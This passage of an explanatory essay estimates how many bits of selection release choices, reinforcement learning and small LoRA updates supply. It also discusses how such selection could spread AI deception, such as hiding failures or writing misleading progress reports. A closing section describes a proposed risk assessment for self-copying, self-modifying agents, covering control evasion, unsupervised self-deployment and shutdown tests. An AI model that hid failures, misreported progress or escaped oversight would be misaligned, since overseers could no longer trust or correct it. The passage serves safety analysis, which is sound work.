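An AI developer who releases one candidate and drops the rest is in that second situation. Merging the parameters of several good candidates might allow faster progress, as recombination does, but Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of descent. $\log_2 N$ is therefore a reasonable upper limit for most choices between models.

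### What ten releases can achieve

Suppose a developer picks the best of 16 candidates at each of ten releases, and each new set of candidates descends from the last winner. These choices supply at most 40 bits. Picking out a one-in-a-million variant takes 20 bits, so the developer seems to have twice as many bits as it needs.

That holds only if selection can reach the variant in stages. The developer examines 160 candidates, so an all-or-nothing trait that occurs once in a million candidates would almost certainly not appear. If the trait instead has five stages, each present in one in 16 candidates and each rewarded, 20 bits are enough, because $16^5$ is just over a million. A set of 16 candidates would lack the next stage 36% of the time, so the five stages would take about eight releases on average. Ten releases would be enough about nine times out of ten.

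Specifying a program takes more. In Avida, the median program that performed EQU had 28 essential instructions, drawn from an alphabet of 26. Specifying 28 such instructions takes

$$28 \times \log_2 26 \approx 132 \text{ bits}$$

or 33 releases at 4 bits each. The real requirement is lower because many programs work. If a million different sequences would do, it falls by 20 bits. The shortest version that Lenski's team could write had 19 instructions, which would take 89 bits.

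Counting essential parts can also greatly overstate how much selection has done. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a model in which the effect of every position in a genome depends on all the others. A population that starts from a random genome of 5 million positions stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Every position then counts as essential, so at two bits per position selection would be credited with 10 million bits, although nearly all of the genome is still random. A trait can therefore depend on a part that selection did not put there.

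Developers use most of their bits of selection to make models more useful, but they can shift other traits by accident. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 candidates scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If a tendency to hide failures has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, choosing the best of 16 for each release would raise that tendency by about 0.18 standard deviations per release. After ten releases, if the candidates kept varying as much as before, the average model would hide failures more readily than about 96% of the first candidates did.

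### Bits from training

Reinforcement learning can supply far more bits than the choice of releases. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, learning whether it passed supplies

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. At one success in a million, it takes about 47,000 episodes to supply a single bit.

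Thinking Machines assume one bit per episode, which gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One of their own experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives 320,000 bits. These figures are likely high, since a model always solves some problems and never solves others, and those provide no information for selection. Even so, the smaller run's figure is 8,000 times that of the ten releases.

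In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with ordinary text prediction. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can guess most of that information from the context, so each token supplies about 3 bits for most of training. Reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit per episode, and an episode can run to more than 10,000 tokens for long reasoning and perhaps a million for a long agent task. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as text prediction does.

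By these figures, an update on a million tokens of text could carry 3 million bits, while one of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning steps carried at most 512 bits. This difference is another reason not to treat an update as a standard unit.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. A graded score could provide more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, because success at a task matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

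### Why few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, builds on that difference in value. Most of the information in text prediction has little to do with any particular task, whereas a pass or fail is entirely about the task. The essay notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. Training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token works less well, even though it supplies many more bits.

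The number of bits required also depends on the starting point. Choosing one book from a library of a million takes 20 bits, however long the books are, because they have already been written. Specifying a misleading 250-token progress report from scratch would take up to 4,000 bits. But if a model already writes such a report one time in a hundred, selecting it takes fewer than 7 bits, or two rounds of choosing the best of 16.

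Experiments confirm that a small change to a model can be enough. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In mathematics experiments by Thinking Machines, an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. *TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta, reports 91% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning that trained just 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits. That is too few to teach a model arithmetic from scratch, so the training must have redirected abilities that the 7-billion-parameter model already had.

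Small improvements can also have large practical effects. Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that most new models are incremental improvements on their predecessors, but that an increment sometimes makes something work that didn't really work before. His example is coding agents, which became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning can't teach a language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. Developers therefore first train models on examples of the behaviour they want, so that some attempts succeed during reinforcement learning. Reinforcing a strategic habit that a model already shows now and then could likewise take only a few bits, while teaching it a scheme that it never produces could take thousands.

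### Testing whether a deployment can evolve

A count of releases leaves out any selection that happens after release. Suppose a company lets a group of agents rewrite their own instructions, and a program keeps the best of 16 every hour. If the company reviews the results once a week, the agents go through 168 rounds of selection between reviews, with a ceiling of 672 bits, compared with 40 bits for the ten releases.

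Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look for loops of this kind. It would examine five properties of a deployment:

- whether agents can copy themselves or start new instances
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist from one version to the next
- whether anything changes those components, for example rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls favour some variants
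- whether the agents can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workflows of an institution

The first four cover copying and Lewontin's three conditions, and the fifth covers what the variants could do and where they could spread. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Testing only the version that began the run would miss every later version.

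They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. Developers could release an agent only if it couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, if they could revoke any variant, and if it passed shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. If AI systems came to replicate without human choice, such records might not be available, and the number of rounds of selection would depend on how fast the systems could copy themselves.

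Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules. Their ancestry records could supply the missing numbers if developers also logged how many copies each variant produces and how often a copy keeps a given behaviour. An auditor could then estimate how quickly a deceptive behaviour would spread, and set the time between reviews accordingly.
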